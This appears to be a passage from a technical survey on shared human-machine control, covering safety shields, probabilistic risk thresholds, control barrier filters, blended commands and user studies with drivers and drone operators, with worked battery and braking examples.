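The learning algorithm, L*, gives the driver sequences of headways, rounded to four levels, and records the acceleration and the mental steps that led to it. If two sequences lead to the same responses whatever headways follow, the algorithm merges them into one state. It then compares the resulting automaton with the driver on random sequences and refines it wherever their responses differ. Because the algorithm supplies the headways itself, it can test rare and dangerous situations that might never appear in a driving log. The final automaton had 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each headway level in each state.

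Hajnorouzi and colleagues then solved a game in which the controller has to keep the car behind the one in front until it reaches its destination, despite errors in the measured headway. The resulting policy has three modes:

| Mode | When it applies | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Headway and time to collision are both above the warning level | Passes on the driver's acceleration unchanged |
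| Advisory | Either falls below the warning level | Prompts the driver to check the gap again |
| Intervention | Either falls below a minimum, such as 1.5 seconds of headway or 2 seconds to collision | Overrides the driver and brakes |

At one point in the published trace, the car is 15 distance units behind the one in front and the driver wants to accelerate, so the controller brakes instead. The trace does not fully match the policy. In one row, the controller is in nominal mode and the driver chooses to slow down, yet the car speeds up.

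The guarantee holds only if the driver behaves like the automaton, which always responds to the same history in the same way, and real drivers do not. Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose running the controller against the full simulated driver and feeding any failures back into the learning step, but they had not yet applied this loop in their case study or tested the controller with people. In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues (2019) instead ran experiments with people to identify the strategies operators use when they check a drone's reported location.

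### What real operators did with the drone task

Protte, Fahr and Quevedo (2020), in *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-loop Control Systems Design*, turned the surveillance mission into a game and had 105 students play it for money. Each student's drone visited ten junctions and could fly up to eight rounds over each. The first picture of a junction earned 25 points. Each further picture had a 50% chance of adding something, and the successful ones added 25, then 20, then 10, then 5 points each. Every round also carried a 2% risk of a crash, which ended the mission and cost the student the drone, worth 400 points. The expected benefit of another round is therefore

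0.5 × gain − 0.02 × 400

This is 4.5 points when the student has 25 points at a junction, 2 points when the student has 50 and −3 points when the student has 70, so the sensible rule is to stop at 70. The equivalent for students who had to decide everything in advance is to fly five rounds over each junction.

The 48 students who decided in advance flew 5.10 rounds on average, almost exactly the recommended number. But Protte and colleagues found that substantial shares of them flew too many rounds or too few, so a model fitted to the average would have described few of the students. The 57 students who saw the result of each round flew more, 5.89 rounds on average. Crash rates were 69% without this feedback and 53% with it, but little can be inferred from them about anyone's judgement, since a student who flew exactly five rounds in every mission would still crash in 64% of them.

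Some students also showed the hot hand fallacy, the belief that a run of luck will continue. After several successful pictures in a row, they kept flying when they should have stopped. Feng and colleagues' model cannot represent this under any parameter values, because a good image always ends the loitering and the operator's only memory is the counter k. An engineer would have to know that recent successes matter and add them to the state.

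### Noticing that the model is wrong

Some errors in the operator model show up at once. Suppose the drone follows the plan for the operator who accepts restricted zones, but the cautious operator is on duty. The drone flies to w2, the operator sends it along r5, and the five-unit route is no longer available. The model gave this choice a probability of zero, so observing it once shows that the model is wrong. The plan may also have no instruction for what to do next, because the algorithm treated that situation as unreachable.

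Errors in the model's rates are harder to spot. If the model predicts 85% good images and the operator's true rate has slipped to 80%, it takes about 200 images for the expected shortfall to reach two standard errors. A rested operator needs only about seven images to cover six waypoints, so this could take nearly 30 missions, and a different operator may be on duty by then. A drop to the tired operator's 59.5% would be detectable within about ten images.

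Engineers can do some checking of the operator model in advance by changing it and synthesising the plan again. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) does this for a drone whose controller blends the operator's commands with its own. If small changes to the model leave the plan almost the same, errors of that size matter little. Hajnorouzi and colleagues expect the controller to keep comparing predicted and observed actions during operation. When these differ, the system could switch to a plan that assumes less about the operator, if engineers have computed one beforehand.

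## Computing the list of permitted choices

A preemptive shield uses an algorithm to compute a table of the actions permitted in each situation. The algorithm needs only the safety rules and a model of how the drone and its surroundings behave, not a model of the operator. At each move, the operator's display shows the actions permitted in the current situation.

### From rules to a table

The algorithm has four steps:

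1. Write each rule as an automaton, a diagram of states and arrows that keeps track of whatever the rule has to remember. For the rule that a drone must leave a restricted zone within two steps, the states are "outside", "one step inside", "two steps inside" and "error".
2. Combine the automata into their product, in which each state records the state of every rule at once. A product state is an error if any rule is in error.
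3. Start with all the states that are not errors. Remove every state in which each action could lead outside the remaining set, and repeat until nothing changes. The states left over form the winning region W.
4. In each state of W, permit exactly the actions that are certain to lead to another state in W.

In symbols, the list for state q is

permitted(q) = {a : δ(q, e, a) ∈ W for every environment move e}

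where δ(q, e, a) is the next state if the operator picks a and the environment does e. Step 3 always finishes, because the number of states is finite and every pass except the last removes at least one.

### A drone that has to get home

Suppose a drone is d steps from its base and has b units of battery. On each move it can go one step further out, hover, or return by one step. Each of these uses 1 unit, or 2 if the wind blows, and the wind counts as the environment's move. At base the drone can wait and recharge. The battery must never fall below 0, and it may be at 0 only at base.

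The table shows the lowest battery level that remains in the set after each pass of step 3.

| Moves from base | At the start | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The first pass removes the state with 1 unit at distance 1, because in wind even the move home takes 2 units. A drone with 3 units at distance 2 survives this pass, since returning leaves it with at least 1 unit at distance 1. The second pass removes it, because 1 unit at distance 1 is no longer in the set. Each pass settles one more distance, and the winning region is

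b ≥ 2d

The drone must always keep enough energy to fly home in constant wind. When the drone is away from base, the shield therefore permits returning if b is at least 2d, hovering if b is at least 2d + 2, and going out if b is at least 2d + 4.

A drone leaves base with 10 units and meets wind on its first two moves out. It is now at distance 2 with 6 units left. Hovering would leave it with at least 4 units, exactly what it needs at distance 2. Returning would also leave at least 4, and it needs only 2 at distance 1. Going out could leave it with 4 units at distance 3, where it needs 6, so the shield greys out that choice. An explanation could show the operator the countertrace, which is steady wind all the way home.

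These limits also depend on when the shield gets the wind measurement. In 2017, researchers built shields for drone operators that read the sensors before computing each list. If the drone could measure the wind for the coming move in this way, it could go out from distance 2 in calm air with 7 units instead of 8.

### What the proof needs from the model

The shield is safe because a drone that starts in W stays in W under every permitted action, and no state in W breaks a rule. The list of permitted actions is never empty, because step 3 removes any state without a safe action. The shield is also as permissive as a safe shield can be, because any action it blocks might lead outside W, where the environment can force a violation.

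Both arguments are about the model, and they fail in different ways when the model is wrong. If a gust drains 3 units instead of 2, a drone that hovers at distance 2 with 6 units is left with 3, which puts it outside W, where the table lists no actions. The drone may still get home if the wind drops, but this is not guaranteed.

An overly pessimistic model keeps the drone safe but makes the shield too strict. In a sheltered valley where every move uses 1 unit, b ≥ d would be enough. Going out from distance 2 with 6 units would leave 5 units for a flight home that needs 3, but the shield would still block this move. This error is hard to discover in operation because nobody can try the blocked move and see it succeed.

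### Accepting a small risk

The worst-case shield blocks going out at distance 2 with 6 units however rare wind is. A probabilistic shield takes its likelihood into account. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of a state s as the lowest probability of a violation within h steps that any way of choosing actions can achieve. The risk of an action a in that state is then the average risk of the states it may lead to:

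risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × risk(s′, h − 1)

Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The shield permits the action if its risk is no greater than a threshold ε.

Suppose the wind blows with a probability of 0.1 on each move, independently of the other moves. Going out from distance 2 and then flying straight home takes four moves, which use 4 units plus one for each windy move. With 6 units, the drone fails only if the wind blows on at least three of the four. The probability of this is

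4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ = 0.0037

A threshold of 0.01 therefore permits going out. The table gives the risk of each action in that state and in the two states that going out can lead to, over a horizon long enough to cover the flight home.

| Situation | Return | Hover | Go out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance 2, 6 units | 0 | 0 | 0.0037 |
| Distance 3, 5 units (after a calm move out) | 0.001 | 0.052 | 0.41 |
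| Distance 3, 4 units (after a windy move out) | 0.028 | 0.34 | 1 |

The horizon h matters as much as the threshold. With h = 2, the risk of going out is zero, because even two windy moves leave the drone with 2 units. With h = 3, the risk is 0.001. The calculation includes the whole flight home only when h is at least 4.

The figure of 0.0037 also relies on the wind being independent from one move to the next, but real wind tends to persist. If the wind blew throughout one flight in ten and not at all on the others, its average frequency would be the same, but the risk of going out would be 0.1, which is 27 times as high and far above the threshold.

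Engineers may also not know how often the wind blows. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) starts with intervals for unknown probabilities and narrows them as data come in. If the probability of wind lies between 0.05 and 0.15, the risk of going out lies between about 0.0005 and 0.012. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the move, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and permits it. The robust shield is the natural choice for a drone with a crew responsible for it, but its list of permitted choices will grow as the estimate improves, so operators may later be allowed a choice they had learned to do without.

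In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) proved a stronger result for models with uncertain probabilities. Their shield allows exactly the policies that stay within the permitted risk under the worst-case probabilities.

Limiting the risk of a whole mission is harder than limiting the risk of each decision. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that when some risk is acceptable, there are models in which no shield both enforces a limit on the total risk and never restricts a safe operator. In a drone version of their example, the wind is equally likely to carry the drone into an eastern or a western valley. Each valley has a safe route and one that always ends in a crash. To keep the arithmetic simple, the limit on the total risk is 50%.

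An operator who would take the fatal route in only one of the two valleys stays within the limit, but one who would take it in both exceeds it. Whether the shield should allow the fatal route in the eastern valley therefore depends on what the same operator would have done in the western one. If no risk is acceptable, this problem does not arise, because the shield forbids both fatal routes. Heck and colleagues rule out shields that use only the path taken so far, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield must work differently.

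Heck and colleagues offer two compromises. Their optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour on the paths not taken and adds up the extra risk on the actual path. When the sum would exceed the limit, the shield restricts the operator to the safest actions. This shield never interferes with a safe operator, but it can let the total risk exceed the limit. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other paths and enforces the limit, but in their tests it permitted the same actions as a shield that accepts no risk.

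With either shield, the list depends on the drone's history. An operator could find a waypoint available in the morning and greyed out in the afternoon, even though the drone is in the same place with the same battery charge.

### When every choice is too risky

A probabilistic shield can permit a move that leads to a state with no acceptable action. In the example, the threshold of 0.01 permits going out from distance 2 with 6 units. If the wind then blows, the drone is at distance 3 with 4 units, and even returning carries a risk of 0.028. Rieder and colleagues call a state dangerous if the drone has not yet broken a rule but the risk of every action exceeds the threshold.

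The shield then needs a fallback. Rieder and colleagues permit only the safest action, which here is returning. They also mention predefined actions such as braking or landing. Landing could be a good fallback over a field but a bad one over a lake, and the shield has no risk figure for landing because the battery model does not include it. Brorholt and colleagues permit every action whose risk is within a chosen margin of the lowest. This leaves the operator some choice when several actions are about equally risky, but at distance 3 with 4 units, any small margin would permit only returning.

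The first probabilistic shields, by Jansen and colleagues, never produced an empty list. They compared each action with the safest one available and blocked any that raised the probability of a violation by more than a threshold. The safest action always passes this test, however dangerous it is.

All these fallbacks make a permitted action harder to interpret. On the same map, a waypoint that is not grey may carry a risk below 1% on one move and close to 3% on the next. A worst-case shield has this problem only once the real system has behaved in a way its model doesn't allow.

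### Safe missions that go nowhere

A shield that enforces only safety can keep a mission from succeeding even when no safety rule is broken. Suppose the drone has to photograph a bridge three moves from base and starts with 10 units of battery. The worst-case shield lets it move from distance 2 to distance 3 only with at least 8 units, so the first two moves must both be calm. If the operator hovers once on the way, the drone will have fewer than 8 units at distance 2 and can't make the last move. The shield still permits hovering because hovering doesn't risk breaking a safety rule.

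If the bridge is four moves out, the last move requires 10 units at distance 3, which this battery can never provide. The operator would see that waypoint greyed out on every flight, but a list of permitted moves would not show that the mission is impossible.

Learning programs have the same problem. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) report that their simulated robot sometimes got stuck, which they describe as a known issue in shielding.

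One remedy is to add a deadline, which turns progress into a safety property. The 2017 drone study required the drone to reach its landing site within 10 steps of a low-battery signal. The shield then blocks any detour that would make the deadline impossible to guarantee. But if the deadline is too tight, there may be no winning region.

Another remedy is to compute W from the mission's goals as well as its safety rules. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that its shield permits exactly the moves that stay in such a region. This restriction keeps the goals within reach but does not make the operator pursue them. The drone in the example can always go home, recharge and try again for a target two moves out, so an operator could fly it back and forth between base and the first waypoint forever.

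To enforce progress, the shield must detect when the operator keeps delaying it. *Follow the STARs* uses strategy templates, which describe infinitely many winning strategies in one compact structure and attach progress requirements to particular parts of the transition graph. Its corrective shield can then determine from the history whether progress is overdue.

### Leaving a driver free within limits

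A list of permitted choices works for waypoints but not for a steering wheel, which has a continuous range of positions. In *Reachability-based Human-in-the-Loop Control with Uncertain Specifications*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues replace the list with control sets. They built their system for a remote operator who has to park a vehicle in one of two spaces, one narrow and one broad, without hitting obstacles. The system has no advance information about which space the operator wants.

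For each parking task i, the algorithm works backwards from the space to find the set Xᵢ of positions from which the vehicle can still complete the task, whatever disturbances occur. While the vehicle is at position x in this set, the control set is

Uᵢ(x) = {u : f(x, u, w) ∈ Xᵢ for every disturbance w}

where u is a command, w is a disturbance and f gives the next position. This is the same test as the one for waypoints, except that the set contains infinitely many commands.

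The system carries out the operator's command unchanged if it lies in either control set. If the command lies outside both sets, the system replaces it with a nearby command from one of them, giving preference to the task it estimates the operator intends. It updates this estimate at every step, favouring tasks that fit the operator's commands and have large control sets. Adding a task never reduces the operator's freedom, unlike adding a safety rule to a shield, which can only shorten the shield's list of permitted choices.

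Gao and colleagues tested the method on a small robotic car with a camera and a mobile data link, which an operator drove from a desk with a steering wheel and pedals. The operator parked in the broad space without a collision, although the system had to correct some commands. Between 1.2 and 2.6 seconds, the system's estimate of which space the operator intended swung back and forth because the sizes of the control sets were changing quickly. A correction then could have pulled the car towards the wrong space. After 4.6 seconds, the car had passed the narrow space, and the control set for parking there became empty.

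Gao and colleagues proved that if both tasks are possible at the start, at least one remains possible throughout. The driver therefore cannot make parking impossible by mistake, which a safety-only shield does not guarantee. But the control sets for reaching a space only keep the vehicle where it can still reach that space, so a driver could stop in the middle of the car park and wait there indefinitely.

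### Rules that change during a mission

All the tables so far require engineers to know the rules before the mission starts. But a robot exploring unfamiliar ground finds new obstacles as it goes, and each one adds a rule. Engineers cannot compute a table in advance for every possible combination of obstacles. Corsi and colleagues divide the area their robot can see into 400 cells, any of which may contain an obstacle, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations.

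They instead compute one shield per cell in advance, which took between about 3 and 19 minutes depending on the precision of the model. When the robot sees which cells contain obstacles, the algorithm combines the corresponding shields by keeping only the actions that all of them permit. Two shields may both permit a move north, after which one would permit only a left turn and the other only a right turn, leaving no action that both permit. The algorithm therefore runs the removal step again on the combined table. Rerunning it was up to five times faster than starting from scratch, because the separate shields had already ruled out many actions.

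Average update times ranged from a fraction of a second to a few seconds. The slower updates would come too late for the simulated robot, which picked a new command every 0.1 seconds, but they would be fast enough for an operator who picks a waypoint every minute.

A new table is useful only if the robot is in that table's winning region. Corsi and colleagues treat everything beyond sensor range as forbidden, so the robot always has a way to stay inside the area it has already seen. If the new table does not cover the robot's current position, the robot keeps using the old one until a later table does.

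Their proof that this is safe requires the obstacles to stand still. It would not cover a case where an authority closes the airspace at distance 1 while the drone is at distance 2. The drone's only way home would then break the new rule, and keeping the old table would mean ignoring that rule. Someone would have to decide in advance which rules the drone may break in such a case.

### How the table grows

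Each rule that needs memory multiplies the number of product states. A seven-step deadline needs about eight states, one for when it is inactive and one for each number of steps remaining. Two such deadlines and a ten-step one give up to 8 × 8 × 11 = 704 combinations, or 9,856 states on a map with 14 waypoints. In Rieder and colleagues' highway example, the table has 358 entries for a fixed-speed car on two lanes and 232,216 for a variable-speed car on three.

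Rules about motion require especially heavy computation because the shield has to store past positions. Cano and colleagues proved that a limit on speed requires one stored position, a limit on acceleration two, and a limit on jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) three. On a road with 100 positions, these limits require up to 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 histories, respectively. Cano and colleagues reduce the work by solving the speed limit first and discarding every history that breaks it before considering acceleration.

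Continuous quantities such as height and speed must first be divided into a grid. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this and tests it on a task in which a player has to keep a ball bouncing. The grid had 1,430,000 cells, and the computation took 218 seconds. Merging neighbouring cells with the same permitted actions reduced the result to 2,972 regions, which the tool stores as a decision tree. Describing the ball by its energy instead of its height reduced the grid to 1,300 cells and the computation to 5 seconds.

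Engineers can also save space by leaving out variables, but this may make the shield unsafe. They could leave out a drone's payload, for example, only if it never affected the battery. The tool runs faster by simulating a sample of points in each cell instead of checking all of them, but this makes its results less certain. The resulting shields had no unsafe runs in 10,000 trials, which is strong evidence that they are safe but not a proof.

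A coarser grid is the simplest way to save space, but it makes the shield stricter. Suppose the drone's battery gauge shows only whether the charge is 0–3, 4–7 or 8–10 units. At distance 2, a reading of 4–7 could mean 4 units, and a windy move home would then leave 2. The gauge would show 0–3, which might mean an empty battery, so the algorithm removes from W the state with a reading of 4–7 at distance 2. A drone that starts with 10 units and has exact readings can always reach distance 2, and distance 3 in calm air, but with this gauge the shield would never let it go beyond distance 1.

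## Correcting a command instead of blocking it

A map can grey out waypoints, but a driver couldn't read a list of permitted steering and pedal positions because it would change many times a second. A safety filter therefore lets the driver act and changes unsafe commands before they reach the wheels and brakes. Like any corrective shield, it can make the vehicle do something nobody asked for.

The filter can leave the driver alone until the last safe moment and then take over completely, or it can step in earlier with the smallest sufficient correction. A third design blends the driver's command with one the machine computes, often throughout the drive.

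### How much room is left

A command that breaks no rule now can still make a later failure unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, account for this with a safety value function:

V(x) = min{g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u))}

Here x is the current state, u is a command and f(x, u) is the next state. The margin g(x), for example the distance to a wall, is negative after a failure. V(x) is the smallest margin the car will ever have if every command from now on is the safest one available. The states where V is at least 0 form the safe set, which corresponds to the winning region of a game. This version has no hostile environment, because each command leads to only one next state.

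Suppose a car is d metres from a wall, travels at v metres per second and can brake at up to 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/16, so

V = d − v²/16

At 20 m/s, the stopping distance is 25 metres. A car 45 metres from the wall therefore has 20 metres to spare.

### Braking late or braking early

A last-resort filter passes the driver's command through while V is above 0 and applies the safest command, here full braking, when V reaches 0. A driver who holds 20 m/s notices nothing until the wall is 25 metres away. The braking then jumps from 0 to 8 m/s², and the car stops just as it reaches the wall.

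This leaves no allowance for delay. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that safe switching needs enough lead time for sensing and for the switch itself. If the filter checks the car ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks. A car with 1 metre to spare at one check would be 1 metre short at the next.

A smoother filter uses a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the car may use up its remaining room. Let Q(x, u) be the smallest margin the car will ever have if it carries out u now and only the safest commands afterwards. At each step, the filter chooses the command u that solves

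minimise ‖u_human − u‖² subject to Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x)

The designer chooses a γ of at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, the car may use at most a tenth of its remaining room per step. A command that meets this condition passes through unchanged. Inside the safe set, the problem always has a solution, because the safest command does not reduce V.

In the braking example, V falls in each step by the distance travelled multiplied by the unused share of the braking power. At 20 m/s with steps of 0.1 seconds, V falls by 2 metres if the driver holds the speed, by about 1 metre at half braking power, and not at all at full braking power. The table shows how hard each filter would brake if the driver were holding 20 m/s at the given distance.

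| Distance to wall | V | Last-resort filter | Smooth filter, γ = 0.9 | Smooth filter, γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 m | 15 m | 0 | 2 m/s² | 0 |
| 35 m | 10 m | 0 | 4 m/s² | 0 |
| 30 m | 5 m | 0 | 6 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 m | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |

Early braking also slows the car, so the later corrections can be gentler than those in the table. If the driver keeps asking for a constant speed, the filter with γ = 0.9 starts braking just inside 45 metres, and the braking peaks at about 6.7 m/s² nearly three seconds later.

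The disadvantage is that the filter also corrects drivers who were about to brake anyway. Someone who plans to start braking firmly at 35 metres will stop in time, but the filter with γ = 0.9 intervenes about half a second before they brake. With γ = 0.7, it would not intervene.

The effect of γ also depends on the length of a time step. At 30 steps per second, a filter with γ = 0.7 would not act in this example until 2.2 metres were left, which makes it nearly a last-resort filter.

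Outside the safe set, the condition has no solution. If V is −1 metre and γ is 0.9, the condition requires a command with a value of at least −0.9, but the best available is −1. *Physical AI* accordingly lists a fallback for failed optimisation among a filter's requirements, along with fresh state estimates and corrective actions that the vehicle can perform.

### Eighty-three drivers in a racing simulator

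Oh and colleagues compared the two kinds of filter in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator, using a steering wheel and pedals. The margin was the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest other car, whichever was smaller. No simple formula gives V for a racing car, so they trained a neural network for more than three weeks to estimate Q. Because Q was an estimate, the filters had no proof of safety.

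Errors in the estimate also made the smooth filter's safety unsatisfactory when it searched all possible commands for the smallest sufficient change. The final version instead tries 2,000 commands on a straight line between the driver's command and the safest one. It picks the one closest to the driver's that meets the condition, although a smaller correction might exist elsewhere.

Of the 83 participants, 29 drove with the smooth filter, 29 with the last-resort filter and 25 with none. The groups had similar average driving experience. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes with their assigned filter or none, then five more minutes without help. For the middle session, participants knew only that they might receive AI assistance, so the group without a filter also controlled for the effect of expecting help.

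To measure how much control drivers kept, the researchers calculated the distance between the driver's input and the input the car received, with steering, throttle and brake each scaled from −1 to 1. As in the braking example, the smooth filter intervened more often than the last-resort filter (30.3% of the time versus 19.7%) but made smaller corrections (a mean change of 0.184 versus 0.305).

The table compares the smooth filter with the two alternatives during the middle session.

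| Measure | Compared with last-resort filter | Compared with no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | Less often, not significant | Less often, significant |
| Collisions | Fewer, not significant | Fewer, not significant |
| Felt control | Higher, significant | Lower, not significant |
| Jerk (abruptness of motion) | Lower, significant | No significant difference |
| Felt smoothness | Higher, significant | Lower, not significant |
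| Satisfaction | Higher, significant | Higher, significant |

Drivers seem to have minded large corrections more than frequent ones. Those with the smooth filter felt more in control than those with the last-resort filter, even though the smooth filter was active for about 1.5 times as long. In the last-resort group, drivers' sense of control and smoothness both fell from the first session to the second.

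Oh and colleagues conclude that the smooth filter does not compromise control or comfort compared with unassisted driving, which is a stronger claim than their results support. The unassisted group had the highest average ratings for both felt control and smoothness. With groups of this size, the study could reliably detect only differences of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a modest loss of felt control.

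The results for collisions are also uncertain. The training did not treat the other car as an adversary, because a filter that guarded against deliberate side-swipes would have made overtaking impossible. Drivers without a filter often left the track while overtaking, which may have left them less time to cause collisions.

Participants rated the last-resort filter as significantly less predictable than the assistance in the unassisted group, but that group had no assistance, so the comparison means little. The predictability measure was also unreliable, because it combined one positive and one negative statement and the answers to the two barely agreed (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.175, where 0.7 is the usual minimum). The questions about whether the corrections made sense to the driver had a higher alpha, 0.562, but it was still below that minimum.

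The final session was meant to reveal over-reliance on the filter. Average lap times in the unassisted group improved from session to session. Both filter groups were fastest with their filter on, then slowed down without it and ended slightly behind the unassisted group. None of these differences was significant, but the pattern is consistent with drivers learning less because the filter helped them. Ten minutes of assistance may also have been too short for drivers to become dependent on it.

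Both filters displayed arrows whenever they intervened. Horizontal arrows showed changes to the steering, vertical arrows showed changes to the throttle or brakes, and longer arrows meant larger changes. Both filter groups saw arrows and the unassisted group had no corrections to see, so the study cannot show whether the display helped. The arrows showed what the filter had changed but not why.

The researchers chose γ = 0.7 after trying the filter themselves, then checked the choice with an automated driver. Raising γ made the ride smoother but increased the total change to the driver's input. Of the values tested, 0.7 had the best combined score, which gave equal weight to three measures, one of control and two of smoothness. A racing driver would probably weight these measures differently from a passenger with motion sickness.

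### Averaging two safe commands

Linear blending computes a weighted average of the two commands:

u = (1 − α) u_human + α u_machine

With α = 0 the operator has full control, and with α = 1 the machine does. The average can be unsafe even when both commands are safe. For example, if the driver steers left around a tree straight ahead and the machine steers right, the car drives into the tree when α = 0.5. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) describes this problem, and *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) adds that it can be very hard to predict when the average will be unsafe.

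One remedy is to check the result of the blending. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) applies a barrier condition to a robot arm's motion after combining the two commands. This reduced the time the arm spent violating the safety limits and kept it further from obstacles. Participants who controlled the arm in virtual reality preferred this system to controlling it unaided, and reported more trust and less interference. Because the comparison was with unaided control, the blending may explain their preference as much as the barrier condition does.

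Results with a walking robot were less clear. *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) describes blended control in which the automation had a weight of 0.3, or 0.1 whenever the operator moved the joystick. Operators had to intervene less than under fully manual control, but the user study found no statistically significant improvement in safety.

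The smooth racing filter also blends commands, in a sense, because each corrected command lies between the driver's command and the safest one. But it chooses the weight at every step, tests the combined command, and leaves the driver's command unchanged if it is already acceptable.

### Fading out the operator near a boundary

Guo, Andersson and Dimarogonas (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixed-Initiative Control under Temporal Tasks*, make the operator's influence depend on the robot's position. Their controller adds the two commands:

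u = u_robot + κ(x) u_human

The factor κ is 1 in open space and falls smoothly to 0 at a chosen safety distance from any forbidden region. If the safety distance is 1 metre and the buffer beyond it is another metre, κ is 1 at 2 metres, 0.5 at 1.5 metres and about 0.07 at 1.25 metres. The operator's joystick gradually loses its effect as the robot approaches the region.

The forbidden regions include obstacles and any states from which the robot can no longer satisfy its hard constraints. The algorithm finds these states by searching a model of the workspace and the task. Violating a soft constraint only adds a penalty, and the operator can push the robot into doing it. In an office simulation, the operator drove a robot down a corridor it was supposed to avoid under a soft constraint. The robot then lowered the weight it gave to that constraint and changed its route. When the operator later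 pushed it towards a room that was off limits under a hard constraint, κ approached 0 and the robot kept following its own plan.

Guo and colleagues proved that the robot stays out of the forbidden regions whatever the operator does, provided its own controller always steers it directly away from the regions' boundaries. The proof also assumes that the robot can change its velocity instantly. The car in the braking example cannot do this, so removing the driver's influence a metre from the wall would be far too late.

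The factor κ also does not depend on the direction of the command. An operator who tries to steer away from the boundary loses as much influence as one who steers towards it. A smallest-correction filter would normally pass on the command to steer away, because that command does not bring the system closer to the boundary. Guo and colleagues also tested the controller on a small robot in a real office, but they did not study how operators reacted as the joystick lost influence.

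### Repairing an operator's habits

The filters so far judge one command at a time. In *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues correct the operator's whole pattern of behaviour. They first learn a human strategy from recorded commands, which gives the probability of each action in each state of an MDP. They then look for the most similar strategy that satisfies the rules with at least a required probability β:

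minimise the largest |σ_h(s, a) − σ_r(s, a)| subject to P(rules hold) ≥ β

Here σ_h(s, a) is the probability that the operator takes action a in state s, and σ_r(s, a) is the repaired probability. The algorithm guesses a maximum deviation and checks whether any strategy within that limit satisfies the rules. If one does, it tries a smaller limit; otherwise, it tries a larger one. Each check halves the range of possible answers, so ten checks determine the answer to within 0.001.

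The main example is a drone that must visit three regions in turn while avoiding restricted zones and two enemy drones. Three people flew the mission in a simulator. The strategy learned from their data broke the rules with a probability of 0.496. The repaired strategy met the required success probability of 0.7 without changing the probability of any action in any situation by more than 0.038. An older method that repaired the strategy step by step needed changes of up to 0.418.

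Such small changes can be enough because they add up over a mission. Suppose a flight consists of 20 equally risky decisions. A 3.4% risk per decision gives about a 50% chance of a violation during the flight, while a 1.8% risk gives about 30%.

Stricter requirements need larger changes. With a required success probability of 0.9 and an average of at most 20 steps to the next region, the maximum deviation was 0.598, so in some situations the drone would behave very differently from how its operator flies it.

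To apply the repair, the system blends the human strategy with a machine strategy that makes up the difference. If the operator's strategy has weight b, the machine's is

σ_m = (σ_r − bσ_h) / (1 − b)

Suppose the operator flies north 60% of the time in some situation and the repaired figure is 57%. With b = 0.5, the machine must choose north 54% of the time, and with b = 0.9 only 30%. Above b = 0.95, the formula gives a negative probability, so no machine strategy can produce the repair. The drone follows the operator with probability b and the machine otherwise, so it might obey a command to fly north on one occasion and ignore it in the same situation on another.

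The guarantee also differs from a filter's. A success probability of 0.7 allows violations in three missions out of ten, and it holds only if the learned strategy describes the operator correctly. When Cubuktepe and colleagues altered the human strategy, the size of the repair barely changed, but the machine's own strategy changed by as much as 0.534, so a system designed for one operator may not suit another. They also assume that operators do not change their behaviour in response to the assistance, although the lap times in the racing study suggest that people might.

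### Measuring how much control is left

Designers can measure operators' control by recording how much the system changes their commands or by asking them how much control they feel. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, did both. They had 24 people use a joystick to guide a robot arm to an object, with α set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Participants then rated four statements about whether the arm had moved as they wanted. All four scores fell as α rose.

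More assistance also produced shorter, more direct movements. Across the trials, higher felt control was correlated with longer paths (0.52), but α affects both, so the correlation does not show that feeling in control causes longer paths. In some trials, participants took a nearly direct path and still rated their control as neutral or better.

When participants could set α themselves with a dial, the average setting was close to 0.5 in 53.6% of trials. The dial started at 0.5, and in two thirds of trials participants didn't touch it during the task, so this may be weak evidence of what people prefer.

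Collier and colleagues propose measuring the angle between the operator's command and the executed one, which a system could do while it runs. Larger angles tended to go with lower ratings. The measure suits their arm, which always moved at the speed the joystick set. It would miss the corrections in the braking example, where the car slows down against the driver's wishes but keeps going straight, so the angle stays at zero. The racing study's measure captures that change but does not distinguish welcome corrections from unwelcome ones.

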